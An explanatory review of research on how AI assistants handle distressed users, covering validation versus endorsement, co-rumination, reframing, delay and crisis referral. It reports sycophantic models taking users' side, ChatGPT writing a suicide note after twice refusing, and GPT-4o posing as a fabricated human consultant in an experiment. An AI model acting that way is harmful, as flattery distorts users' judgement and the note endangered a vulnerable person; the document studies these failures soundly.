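A listener can validate every feeling someone expresses and still leave them worse off. In a 2002 study of children's friendships, the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination for repeatedly discussing a problem with a supportive listener in a way that prolongs the distress. Children who did it more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. If an assistant spent an hour validating each message about the meeting and asking for more detail, it could draw the employee into the same pattern, even if it never criticised the manager.

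*Intra- and interpersonal emotion regulation and adjustment symptoms in couples* (Horn and Maercker, 2016) examines two habits in adult relationships. Co-brooding is the harmful part of co-rumination, in which someone passively repeats the same complaints to a partner. In co-reappraisal, someone talks to their partner to see the situation differently. Horn and Maercker surveyed 73 men and 73 women who were still feeling the effects of a stressful event in the past year, along with their partners.

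Men who co-brooded more were more preoccupied with the event and had more trouble with daily life, even after the researchers controlled for how much the men brooded alone. Women who co-brooded more also had more symptoms, but the link weakened once the researchers accounted for the women's other habits. Women who tried to reappraise with their partner had fewer depressive symptoms, but men who did so did not.

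The survey measured people only once, so co-brooding may be a result of distress as much as a cause. Its co-brooding questions also covered whether people felt misunderstood by their partner, so they measured conversations that go badly. An assistant doesn't run out of patience, so a user could repeat the same complaint every night and feel understood each time. That would be more like the close friendships Rose studied.

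Co-reappraisal, in which people look together for a new perspective on a problem, does not reliably benefit them. Kalaora, Bolger and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the link between social emotion regulation and relationship satisfaction*, analysed 97 American couples and found that those who co-reappraised more were no more satisfied with their relationship. The questionnaire counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. The researchers suggest that a new interpretation may be less convincing when it comes from someone else, and that offering one may signal that negative feelings are unwelcome. An assistant that answered every complaint with an alternative explanation could run into both problems, so the point at which it moves on from validation matters.

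### Soothing, reframing and endorsing in GPT-5.6

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined whether comfort and agreement go together in a language model's replies. They worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine things a reply to a distressed person might do. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures that tend to rise and fall together, to sort the nine into three factors, called Soothe, Reframe and Endorse.

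| Factor | Dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | "It makes sense that you're furious." |
| Soothe | Regulatory containment (lowering arousal) | "You can decide about the email tomorrow." |
| Soothe | Esteem support | "You've put a lot into that job." |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | "He may have been under pressure himself." |
| Reframe | Psychoeducation (explaining a general pattern) | "Angry people tend to see hostile motives." |
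| Reframe | Moral discordance (disputing a verdict) | "He was entitled to question your figures." |
| Endorse | Moral concordance (agreeing with a verdict) | "He was wrong to do that." |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement (stating the user's theory as fact) | "He wants you out." |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | "You should be livid." |

The researchers took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums, half of them for venting and half for advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times: once with no special instruction, once with a short prompt to reply as a close friend and once with a matching prompt to reply as a licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then judged whether the behaviour for each dimension was present in each reply and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. Both models successfully scored 8,930 replies.

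How comforting a reply was (Soothe) was almost unrelated to how much it took the user's side (Endorse), with a correlation of .04. Endorse also correlated only weakly with Reframe, at −.10. The near-zero correlation between Soothe and Endorse is the best evidence that developers could reduce the agreement and keep the comfort. The model already soothed far more often than it endorsed, with each Soothe behaviour appearing in 80% to 93% of replies and each Endorse behaviour in 19% to 40%.

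Both personas made replies more soothing than the default, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. The friend prompt also raised the Endorse factor by 0.21 and lowered Reframe by 0.08, while the therapist prompt did the opposite, lowering Endorse by 0.10 and raising Reframe by 0.22. These shifts are modest, but they came from a prompt of two short sentences. The gap in endorsement between the personas was wider for venting posts, which also drew more endorsement overall.

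The friend-style replies stated the user's theory as fact more often than the therapist-style replies did, by 13 percentage points, and agreed with the user's moral judgements more often, by 7 points. Emotional amplification was about equally common in both, so a developer who looked only for inflammatory language would miss most of the difference.

Even trained people find endorsement hard to recognise. Two raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was .80 on Soothe, .69 on Reframe and only .40 on Endorse (uncertainty range .04 to .64). The two model judges matched the experts' average fairly well on Endorse, at .63 and .65, but this is only moderately reassuring because that average combines the scores of two people who often disagreed.

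Chi and colleagues also asked 94 American adults without clinical training to rate replies. By majority vote, they caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. They caught 67% of the reframing, so endorsement may not be uniquely hard to spot. But individual lay raters hardly agreed with each other about endorsement. Their agreement was .08 on a similar scale, compared with .27 for reframing and .29 for soothing.

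The same people rated the three versions about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the default replies averaged 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. A company that relied on such ratings could give its assistant a friendlier persona without noticing that the assistant had started taking sides more often. However, the raters were reading replies to a stranger's post, and users who are upset themselves might react differently.

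The study covers only first replies and did not measure how anyone felt or behaved after reading them. It therefore can't show whether the friend-style replies would leave users angrier, or whether endorsement builds up over a conversation. The second question matters because co-rumination depends on repetition.

### What endorsement does to people in a conflict

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how sycophancy in advice about personal conflicts affects people. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The journal version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment and brings the number of participants to 2,405.

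The researchers first found that 11 models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The Decoder gives the example of someone who asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human answer on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

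The models also cleared the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes where the community had blamed the poster. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it seems, because the models could answer only that the poster was or wasn't at fault, and random answers would have cleared about half of the posters too. The tests date from March to August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified and morally acceptable or unjustified and unacceptable.

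After the live conversation, people whose actions the model had approved of rated themselves about 25% more in the right than people it had criticised, a difference of roughly one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people who received approval felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

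In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded like a warm friend or a neutral machine, and the friendly tone did not significantly change either judgement. The judgements depended on whether the reply approved of the participant's conduct. This fits the near-zero correlation between soothing and endorsing in GPT-5.6. The approving replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect. A reply to the employee that never mentions what the manager might have been thinking could have a similar effect.

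Participants rated the approving replies as better and, in the live conversations, said they were 13% more likely to return for similar questions. Chi and colleagues' lay raters showed no clear preference between friend-style and therapist-style replies, perhaps because these differ much less than approval and condemnation do.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, so some of the gap between the groups may come from criticism making people more contrite. They say that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. If so, a user might also hear "it makes sense that you're furious" as "you're right", however carefully a developer separates validation from agreement. The experiments did not test a reply that validated the feeling and withheld judgement, which is the comparison an assistant's developers most need. They also measured only intentions, not whether participants went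 on to apologise.

The two teams would score some replies in opposite ways. Suppose a user says they think they did something wrong, and the assistant says they didn't. Cheng and colleagues would count this as sycophancy if the user was hoping to hear it. Under the rubric Chi and colleagues used, it would be moral discordance, which is part of Reframe, because it contradicts the user's verdict. A reply can therefore contradict what a user says and still tell them what they want to hear, and a message doesn't always show what that is.

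### When endorsement is right

A user might write that their partner hit them last night for coming home late, and ask whether they are wrong to be angry. A reply that says only that the anger makes sense leaves open whether the partner was justified. The user needs to hear that the partner was wrong to hit them and that they did nothing to deserve it. A reply that says this would score high on moral concordance in Chi and colleagues' rubric, and they accept that moral agreement can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly. A model trained simply to minimise Endorse would learn to avoid the right answer in this case.

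The assistant has heard only one side here, as it has with the employee. But hitting someone for coming home late is wrong on any plausible version of the evening, so the assistant can judge it without more facts, whereas judging whether the manager wants the employee gone requires knowing what the manager is thinking. Agreeing that nobody should hit a partner for being late also does little harm if the user's story is untrue, while doubting a true story could discourage the user from asking for help again.

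The assistant should endorse only the verdict. It can't know that the partner will never change, and telling the user to leave tonight without a plan could put them in more danger. The same reasoning applies to the employee. If the manager called the employee a degrading name in front of ten people, the assistant can say that this was wrong without agreeing that it was part of a plan to get rid of the employee.

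### When even validation may mislead

A persecutory delusion is a fixed false belief that other people intend to cause harm. Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are sending signals through the wall to injure them, and that terror has kept them awake for three nights. Replying that the terror makes sense would be ordinary validation. But the terror makes sense mainly if the signals are real, so the user could easily take the reply as confirmation that they are.

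Kuo and colleagues make a related suggestion, that validation helped less with fear in some participants because it may seem to confirm that the threat exists. Neither they nor Cheng and colleagues set out to study people with delusions, and Greville-Harris and colleagues excluded volunteers with any history of psychological disorder. The danger is therefore a plausible inference from studies of other groups.

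Linehan's levels suggest a safer reply. The assistant should avoid Level 5, because telling the user that anyone would be frightened implies that the signals are real. Level 2 requires only that the assistant reflect the fear and exhaustion, which accepts the distress as real without confirming the belief. The assistant can then say that it has no reason to believe the neighbours are doing this, and ask whether someone the user trusts could be with them tonight.

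Abuse and delusion can also look the same in a short message. "He's tracking me through my phone" could come from someone whose former partner has installed tracking software, or from someone becoming seriously ill. The assistant might strengthen a delusion if it agreed automatically, or abandon a victim if it automatically doubted the claim. It can take the fear seriously without deciding whether the claim is true, and ask what the user has noticed. An answer such as "he turned up at the restaurant I'd booked an hour earlier" would make it much more likely that the tracking is real.

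## Redirection by reframing, distraction and referral

Redirection means moving a person from the present focus of their distress to another interpretation, activity or source of help. Most de-escalation eventually involves redirection, because an employee who feels understood may still be furious and still have the email open. An assistant can redirect someone in at least five ways.

| Form | What it aims to change | A reply to the employee |
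|---|---|---|
| Reframing | What the event means | "Did he speak to anyone else that way today?" |
| Distraction | What the person is thinking about | "Could you put a film on for an hour?" |
| Calming the body | Physical arousal | "Try breathing out slowly for a minute or two." |
| Delay | When the person acts | "Leave it in your drafts until nine tomorrow." |
| Referral | Who else knows and can help | "Is there a colleague you trust who saw it happen?" |

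Reframing, distraction and calming the body are all meant to make the employee less angry. Delay and referral can succeed even if the anger stays. An employee who goes to bed furious without sending the email has still avoided acting rashly, and talking to a colleague who witnessed the meeting may help them more than a better mood would.

### Letting anger out

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Activities that lower physical arousal, such as meditation, breathing exercises and muscle relaxation, reduced anger and aggression by an average of 0.63 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.43 to 0.82), which is a fairly large effect. Activities that raise arousal, which many people think of as a release for anger, reduced anger and aggression by 0.02, or effectively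 nothing. Hitting or kicking an object had no significant effect, and jogging increased anger by 0.71. Ball games helped somewhat, perhaps because people enjoy them.

A breathing exercise suggested by an assistant should have a much smaller effect than 0.63. The calming programmes averaged about 13 sessions, although those with more sessions did not work better. More importantly, the employee has been provoked, and when researchers provoked participants beforehand, for instance by insulting an essay they had written, the effect was only 0.22 and just missed statistical significance. Kjærvik and Bushman nevertheless describe calming as effective "even when participants were provoked", which is more than this result supports.

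People who rated their own anger reported a large improvement, but when someone else rated it, the effect was 0.10 and not significant. Some participants may have reported the improvement they thought a course should produce. Programmes delivered by a digital device reduced anger by 0.40, so calming exercises do not seem to need a human instructor. Activities that combined relaxation with a mental component worked about twice as well as purely physical ones (0.73 against 0.34).

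Walking, which people often recommend to someone who is angry, had an average effect of 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero, though it would still take the employee away from the keyboard.

### Comforting and reframing listeners

The people in those studies mostly exercised, hit things or meditated, whereas someone who vents to an assistant is telling a story to a listener. *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) tested how a listener should respond. In the study, 89 people watched a short film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each then discussed it for five to ten minutes with a close friend, partner or sibling. The researchers had secretly told this listener to be either empathic or emotionally neutral, and either to offer a positive perspective or to give no opinion. The participants watched the film again two days later, and both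 times they rated how much it had upset them from 1 to 10.

| Listener's instructions | Upset after the conversation | Upset two days later |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | 7.55 | 7.15 |
| Neither comfort nor reframe | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Comfort and reframe | 6.50 | 6.09 |
| Reframe only | 5.82 | 5.30 |

Reframing reduced upset by about half a standard deviation straight after the conversation and by about 0.6 two days later. Comforting increased upset by about 0.4 at first and made no difference two days later. However, comforted participants felt closer to their listener and less lonely on the first day. They also tended to say that the conversation had helped them when asked a set of questions that included whether it had reduced their negative feelings, although it had not reduced them. A developer who asks users whether a chat made them feel better could likewise conclude that it reduced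 their upset when it didn't.

An earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues, which Nils and Rimé describe, had a similar result. People who talked to a listener who challenged their view of a distressing film recovered better than people who did not talk. Those who talked alone or to a validating listener recovered no better than those who did not talk.

The reframing that worked included validation. Its instructions told listeners, even those who were supposed to stay neutral, to insist that the participant's emotions were "completely normal and legitimate", so the result doesn't show that assistants should skip the sympathy. The listeners also had true good news to offer, since pictures like those in the film had led to tougher laws on sex tourism, the closure of the cattle markets and the prosecution of war criminals. An assistant knows nothing comparable about the manager, and "he may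 have been under pressure" is only a guess. The film also concerned strangers, and none of the participants was planning to do anything about it that night.

### When people do not want a new perspective

People's choices suggest that reframing is hardest to use when someone is most upset. In three experiments reported in *Emotion-Regulation Choice*, Sheppes and colleagues exposed participants to emotional pictures or unpredictable electric stimulation and let them choose between reappraising the experience and distracting themselves by thinking about something else. Participants tended to prefer reappraisal when the experience was mild and distraction when it was intense. The researchers think this is because distraction blocks an emotion before it builds, whereas reappraisal requires the person to keep engaging with whatever is upsetting them.

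*Emotion regulation fast or slow* (2025) calls this preference a robust finding. According to *Emotion regulation strategy usage in a quasi naturalistic context* (2023), laboratory experiments suggest that distraction also becomes more effective as intensity rises, although such experiments leave out much of real life. The electric shock used in an experiment ends, but the employee will have to face the manager again at work, and watching films for an evening will not change what the employee believes about him.

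The participants were also choosing for themselves. Someone who has just been humiliated may well put a film on, but might be hurt if another person suggested it. An assistant that suggests a distraction can sound as if it is changing the subject, so asking what usually helps the user switch off probably works better.

Some people are wary of reframing however intense their emotions are. The New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need* reports research by the psychologist Denise Marigold and her co-authors on support for people with low self-esteem. In imagined situations, in a staged conversation and in reports of support they had recently received, they were less receptive than people with high self-esteem to positive reframing, such as "at least you learned something". The two groups were equally receptive to validation, such as "that really sucks".

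Friends partly knew this but didn't act on it. In real conversations they offered reframing to both groups equally often, and offered validation less often to the people with low self-esteem. When the reframing was poorly received, the friends felt worse about the conversation, themselves and the friendship. An assistant has no such feelings to discourage it, so it could keep offering reframing indefinitely.

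These studies measured whether people welcomed support, but unwelcome advice can still do good. A user can close the chat at any time, though, so reframing has to be at least tolerable. An assistant that says "At least you learned something" is also telling people how to feel about the event. If it instead asks the employee whether the manager was rude to others, it is asking for a fact, and the answer might support the employee's theory.

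### Validate first, then redirect

Clinicians commonly validate before they redirect. Richmond and colleagues' guidelines for agitated patients follow this order, as do most of the example replies given so far for the employee. A reframe without prior acknowledgement can easily sound invalidating, and Greville-Harris and colleagues found that invalidation makes stressed people feel worse. Nils and Rimé also argue that people who have just had an upsetting experience hold on to their first interpretation of it, and that people mostly mention comfort and support when asked why they talk about a bad experience.

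This evidence supports including validation more than it supports a particular order. Nils and Rimé compared listeners who comforted, reframed, did both or did neither. They suggest at the end of the paper that listeners comfort first and reframe later, but they did not compare the two orders. They found no sign that comfort made reframing work better or worse, though with only about 22 people in each group they could have missed a moderate effect.

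That suggestion also covers a longer period than people usually assume. Nils and Rimé recommend comfort just after the event and reframing "later on", once the person is more open to it. An assistant that applies the rule within one message offers a sentence of sympathy and then a new interpretation. If Nils and Rimé are right about why people resist, one kind sentence will not make the employee ready to reconsider their view of the manager tonight, though they might be ready by the weekend.

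Waiting too long to redirect is also a problem, because endless validation can turn into co-rumination. The more successful counsellors in Althoff and colleagues' study got to problem-solving sooner than the others. No fixed number of validating replies would suit everyone, but if the user starts repeating details or asks what to do, those are reasonable signs that it's time to move on. An assistant can also ask whether the employee wants to work out what the manager meant or just get through the evening.

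### Chatbots that guide reappraisal

Developers were building reappraisal into chatbots before large language models could hold an open conversation. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history. Woebot and Wysa led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and reduced stress and negative feelings, but their scripts could not adapt much to what a user wrote. Later, Sharma and colleagues showed that language models could help people spot distorted thoughts and offer fitting alternatives. Zhan and colleagues gave models written psychological principles to follow, and clinical psychologists judged the resulting reappraisals closer to established principles than ones people had written. Language models have therefore been able to write good reframes for some time, but it is harder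 to show that a reframe helps someone who is upset.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead used a chatbot that supplied no reframes. They asked 100 employees of a large American technology company to discuss a stressful situation at work with the chatbot, which was built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It asked 11 questions, acknowledging each answer and requesting more detail where necessary. The first seven covered what had happened, what the person thought and felt about it, and how they behaved as a result. The last four invited them to reconsider. The researchers put reappraisal last because people find it hard to examine a thought before they have set it out, but did not test another order.

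Average stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, a modest improvement of about a third of a standard deviation of the individual changes. The study had no control group and counted only people who finished. One participant compared the session to journaling, and writing alone might have produced the same fall. Participants also chose when to reflect and spent 23 minutes on average, which is a long time for someone about to send a message.

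Participants' comments are more useful to a designer than the average result. One, who began the session feeling unsupported by colleagues, came to wonder whether they were burnt out in the role. Another wanted the chatbot to challenge them more, and a third disliked having to relive the situation after already explaining it to their team. One complained that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable and wanted a solution, when the other team had shown otherwise.

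Two of the questions would be risky for the employee. Question 8 asks whether the trigger "justifies the intensity of your thoughts and feelings", which someone who has just been humiliated could easily hear as an accusation of overreacting. Question 9 asks how seeing the trigger as a challenge instead of a threat might change the response. But if the manager is trying to get rid of the employee, the trigger is a threat, and the employee would do better to start keeping records. Reappraisal should aim for a more accurate view of the situation, even though that view will sometimes be more negative.

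### Delaying the email

Delay is probably the most useful form of redirection for the employee, though the direct evidence for it here is slight. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest that counting to ten or a hundred before responding might give arousal time to fade, but their comparison of calming activities covers meditation, mindfulness, relaxation and yoga, and gives no separate figure for counting.

The main reason to delay is that the employee cannot take back an email to the whole company if they regret it, whereas if they wait until morning and still want to send it, they have lost only one night. An assistant can make this argument without knowing whether the manager is a bully, and the employee can accept it while still believing that he is.

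Someone this angry will probably ignore a vague suggestion to think it over. A better reply would offer help and name a time: "I'll help you with this. Let's leave the address line empty tonight and look at it again at nine." This reply keeps the decision with the employee and is less likely to start an argument than a refusal.

But spending the evening perfecting the draft could backfire. Nils and Rimé argue that going over an event without reinterpreting it brings back the original emotion. The assistant could instead help the employee write down the date, who was present and what the manager said, and then suggest stopping there. The employee will need those facts for any complaint, and will remember them less clearly next week.

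An assistant should suggest delay only for acts that can wait. A user with a pounding heart should not wait if the cause might be a heart attack, and someone whose partner hit them last night may need to get to safety today. For a user who is thinking about suicide, getting through the night is a sensible goal, but someone other than the assistant should also know that the user is having these thoughts.

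### Referral when nobody else knows

Referral differs from the other forms because its main purpose is to bring in another person. When the danger is serious, an assistant should usually try it even if the user would rather talk only to the assistant. How it does so matters a great deal. If someone has spent an hour working up to saying they want to die and receives a block of standard text with a phone number, they may conclude that the listener wants to be rid of them. An employee who gets the same text for writing "this job is killing me" will think the assistant isn't following the conversation.

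Research on crisis lines gives some support to this complaint. Gould and colleagues found that feeling listened to predicted better outcomes for suicidal callers, while receiving a referral did not. A referral that ends the conversation may therefore remove the more helpful part of the support.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the opposite failure. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided for months in ChatGPT, using a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. She was living with her parents, one of whom is a psychologist who studies depression, and seeing a human therapist. Neither her parents nor her therapist knew she was suicidal. Her parents learned of the conversations months after her death, when her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of them on Rottenberg's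 laptop.

When she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included seeking professional help, preparing a safety plan and calling 988. It is unclear whether she called. Her mother, Laura Reiley, thinks the advice was easy to ignore because so much of it came as bullet points. ChatGPT later refused twice to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one, and still no other person learned of the danger. The reply with the six-step plan would have passed an audit that checked only whether a chatbot had mentioned a crisis line.

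The advice to see a therapist was also of little use to Rottenberg, who already had one. She had not told her therapist the truth. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a non-profit for people with suicidal thoughts, read the log for NPR and said that ChatGPT should have explored why. Whiteside would have begun by asking what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day and what had happened just before they started. She also saw shame in the log that the chatbot did not recognise or question.

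Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have opened up to someone and might still be alive. This is plausible, though we cannot tell from the log whether she is right. In Nils and Rimé's study, participants who were comforted felt less alone but did not recover, and someone who gets that relief from software every night may feel less need to tell a person. However, people hid suicidal thoughts from their families and therapists long before chatbots existed, and Reiley describes her daughter as deeply ashamed of struggling.

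A smaller, more specific referral would have been more useful. The assistant could have asked what made it hard to tell the therapist, offered to help write two sentences to read out at the next appointment, and asked afterwards how it had gone. It could have kept listening in the meantime, so that the referral did not feel like a dismissal. The referral would still have worked only if Rottenberg chose to tell the therapist.

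Since May 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users name a Trusted Contact, who must agree to the role. If the system detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained staff then reviews the case. If they see a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in, with no details of the chat.

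Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, called this "kind of a small step in the right direction". A user can avoid it by opening another account, and someone who asks a friend to be their contact and gets no answer may feel worse. People who hide their distress out of shame also seem among the least likely to sign up. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures.

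Wilcox would prefer a trained person to be able to join the conversation, but the number of such conversations would make this difficult. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this would be more than 1.35 million people. If a counsellor joined a conversation with only one in a hundred of these people, that would be about 13,500 conversations a week.

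## Whether support from an AI lowers distress

Feeling heard, feeling calmer and coping better later are separate outcomes, and most experiments on AI support measure only one or two of them. An employee who tells an assistant about a humiliating meeting could feel understood and still be furious, or could calm down that night and be no better able to deal with the manager the next week. Many of these experiments also used GPT-4o or older models, so their results may understate how good current assistants' replies can be.

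### Feeling heard

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, summarise a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues in which AI-generated replies made people feel more heard than human replies did. The same replies made people feel less heard when they learned that an AI had written them. In four experiments with 556 people, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that readers rated AI replies to personal stories as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders and other humans, though the readers were judging replies to somebody else.

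In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) studied support for people facing verbal harassment. They chose six abusive social media comments and collected 3,652 replies to them from 604 laypeople, 216 mental health professionals and four language models. Another 431 people each imagined receiving one of the comments, read one reply from each of the three kinds of source, and rated each reply on seven-point scales.

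| Who wrote the reply | Felt heard | Felt able to cope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.43 | 5.45 |
| Mental health professional | 4.15 | 3.83 |
| Layperson | 4.39 | 3.96 |

These differences are large. They held when the researchers controlled for reply length, and among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment themselves. However, the professionals had to answer a bare comment in a text box without being able to ask the person anything, which is not how they normally work.

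The coping scores are harder to interpret. One question was whether the reply helped the reader make a plan, and the models suggested 5.6 coping strategies per reply, compared with 1.3 for the humans. About two-thirds of the models' suggestions involved engaging with the problem, for instance by confronting or reporting the harasser or seeking support. Laypeople mostly recommended ignoring or blocking the harasser, which may well be better when the abuser is an anonymous stranger. The participants felt more able to cope, but nobody tested whether the advice would have worked.

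People can also feel understood by a system that has misread them. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 adults an AI companion called PAIR for 14 days. Across 1,093 sessions, participants described an event and rated how pleasant their emotion was and how activated and in control they felt, while PAIR estimated the same three things from their words. Their average rating of PAIR's understanding was 5.45 out of 7, but these ratings were almost unrelated to how accurate its estimates were. Participants said they felt understood because PAIR asked follow-up questions and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. Mood improved slightly more in sessions with higher ratings for understanding (correlation .13).

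### What changes when people know it is an AI

Bergner and colleagues told participants only that they had "reached out for support" and received a reply, whereas people who use ChatGPT or Claude know they are talking to an AI. Knowing this can change the effect of the words. Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, describe nine experiments by Rubin and colleagues (2025) in which people found the same message less supportive and caring when it was labelled as coming from an AI.

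Li and Shih then tested whether the label also affects anger, in an experiment that closely resembled the employee's case. They asked 1,208 employed Americans to describe a recent incident at work that had made them angry and to discuss it with an expert for at least five rounds of messages. The expert was always GPT-4o, which tried to reframe the incident. About half the participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the rest believed they were talking to a consultant called Emily Carter, who had a fabricated LinkedIn profile. In some conversations the model also validated the participant's feelings. Overall, anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale. The table shows the average fall in each group.

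| What participants believed | Reframing only | Reframing with validation |
|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| They were talking to a human | 1.24 | 1.49 |

Labelling support as coming from an AI reduced its benefit by about 0.3 points, and validation added nearly as much, so validating support labelled as AI helped about as much as non-validating support presented as human.

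The label's true effect could be smaller, because the researchers dropped 87 people who did not believe in Emily Carter. To test validation, they prompted the model to say that it shared the participant's feelings, with examples such as "I feel concerned too", and to mention times it had felt the same way. An assistant can't honestly claim such memories. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much an assistant would gain by saying only that the anger is understandable.

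Other experiments found that support was no less effective when people thought it came from an AI. In *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 279 people vent to a chatbot and told some of them that a human was replying. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups.

Raveendhran and Foulk found that people were less distressed after hearing a supportive message if they thought it came from an AI. Participants played a bookshop employee who arrives late because of traffic and is treated rudely by a supervisor. They all then heard the same recorded message of support. In an experiment with 600 people, those who thought the message came from an AI reported less stress and less anxiety than those who thought it came from a co-worker (3.19 against 3.73 for anxiety on a five-point scale). In a second experiment, the results were similar when the AI was compared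 with a stranger from a support hotline. The researchers attribute this to people worrying less about what an AI would think of them. Another 448 people described a bad encounter of their own and received a reply from either a real person or GPT-3.5. Those who heard from the AI again worried less about being judged, but the two groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, stress or negative mood.

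The results may conflict because people want different things from a listener. Someone who has just been told off for lateness may be embarrassed and glad that no person is watching, while someone angry about an injustice may want a human to take their side. This is a guess, since none of these experiments compared shame with anger, but it fits the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who told ChatGPT what she was hiding from her therapist.

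Most of this research also assigns people to an AI or a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that people tend to pick the human when they can choose. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that AI support has an advantage only when people have chosen it. The employee asked for help with an email, so an assistant that also offers comfort may do less good than these experiments with willing participants suggest.

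### Feeling calmer

Li and Shih's participants were clearly less angry after the conversation, but we can't tell how much of this was due to the AI. They had written at least 80 words about the incident and answered five messages, with a wait of 30 to 50 seconds before each reply. Some of their anger might have faded over that time even if nobody had replied. Comparisons with people who only write are more useful, but their results conflict.

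The best result for AI comes from *AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025). According to a summary by Singapore Management University, participants recalled a frustrating experience with another person, then either talked to the chatbot My AI for ten minutes or typed their reflections into a Word document. The chatbot reduced anger, fear and frustration more than writing did, but had no significant advantage for sadness or stress. The greater reduction in anger is encouraging for de-escalation, since anger makes the employee want to send the email tonight.

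Two other studies are less favourable. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* tested an earlier chatbot. People who only answered its questions about a stressful event rated it at least as effective as people who also received advice or sympathy did. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, people who had regular friendly chats with an AI did no better on most emotional measures than people who kept a journal. In an exploratory analysis, the chatters' self-esteem fell while the journal writers' rose. Together, the studies suggest that a good part of the relief people get from an assistant comes from typing, and that the replies may add something when the person is angry or afraid.

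Some studies never measure relief directly. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) had 140 people discuss something that had angered or frightened them with either one AI agent or two. Those who talked to two agents rated the support as more effective (5.39 versus 4.83 on a seven-point scale). Participants rated their emotions only before the conversation. Afterwards they said whether they felt better, but Nils and Rimé's results suggest that this is a poor guide to whether they were less upset.

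### Anger and heart rate during a conversation

To stop an angry person from sending an email tonight, an assistant has to help within minutes. No randomised trial appears to have tracked anger or bodily arousal while angry people were talking to an AI. Li and Shih measured anger before and after the conversation, and Hu and colleagues measured it after each session.

The nearest evidence comes from *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 adults who used a stress-support chatbot for four weeks. Thirty of them wore a ring that recorded their heart rate, which averaged 76.4 beats per minute during conversations, compared with 80.7 in the hour before and 80.4 in the hour after.

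The researchers do not credit the chatbot with this drop in heart rate. They did not adjust for physical activity, and people usually sit still to type, which would also explain why heart rates rose again afterwards. The other 30 participants had no rings, so the study had no readings for comparison. Participants rated themselves as calmer and in a better mood after talking, whether or not their chatbot had access to ring data.

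Quan and colleagues report that when participants began a session anxious, their mood rose by 1.9 points on a nine-point scale and their arousal fell by 0.5. When they began calm, their arousal rose by 0.9. This pattern looks like successful regulation, but much of it could appear without any help from PAIR, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time. The average improvement in mood across all sessions, 0.5 points, is harder to explain this way, but the study had no control group, so the improvement could have come from describing the event alone.

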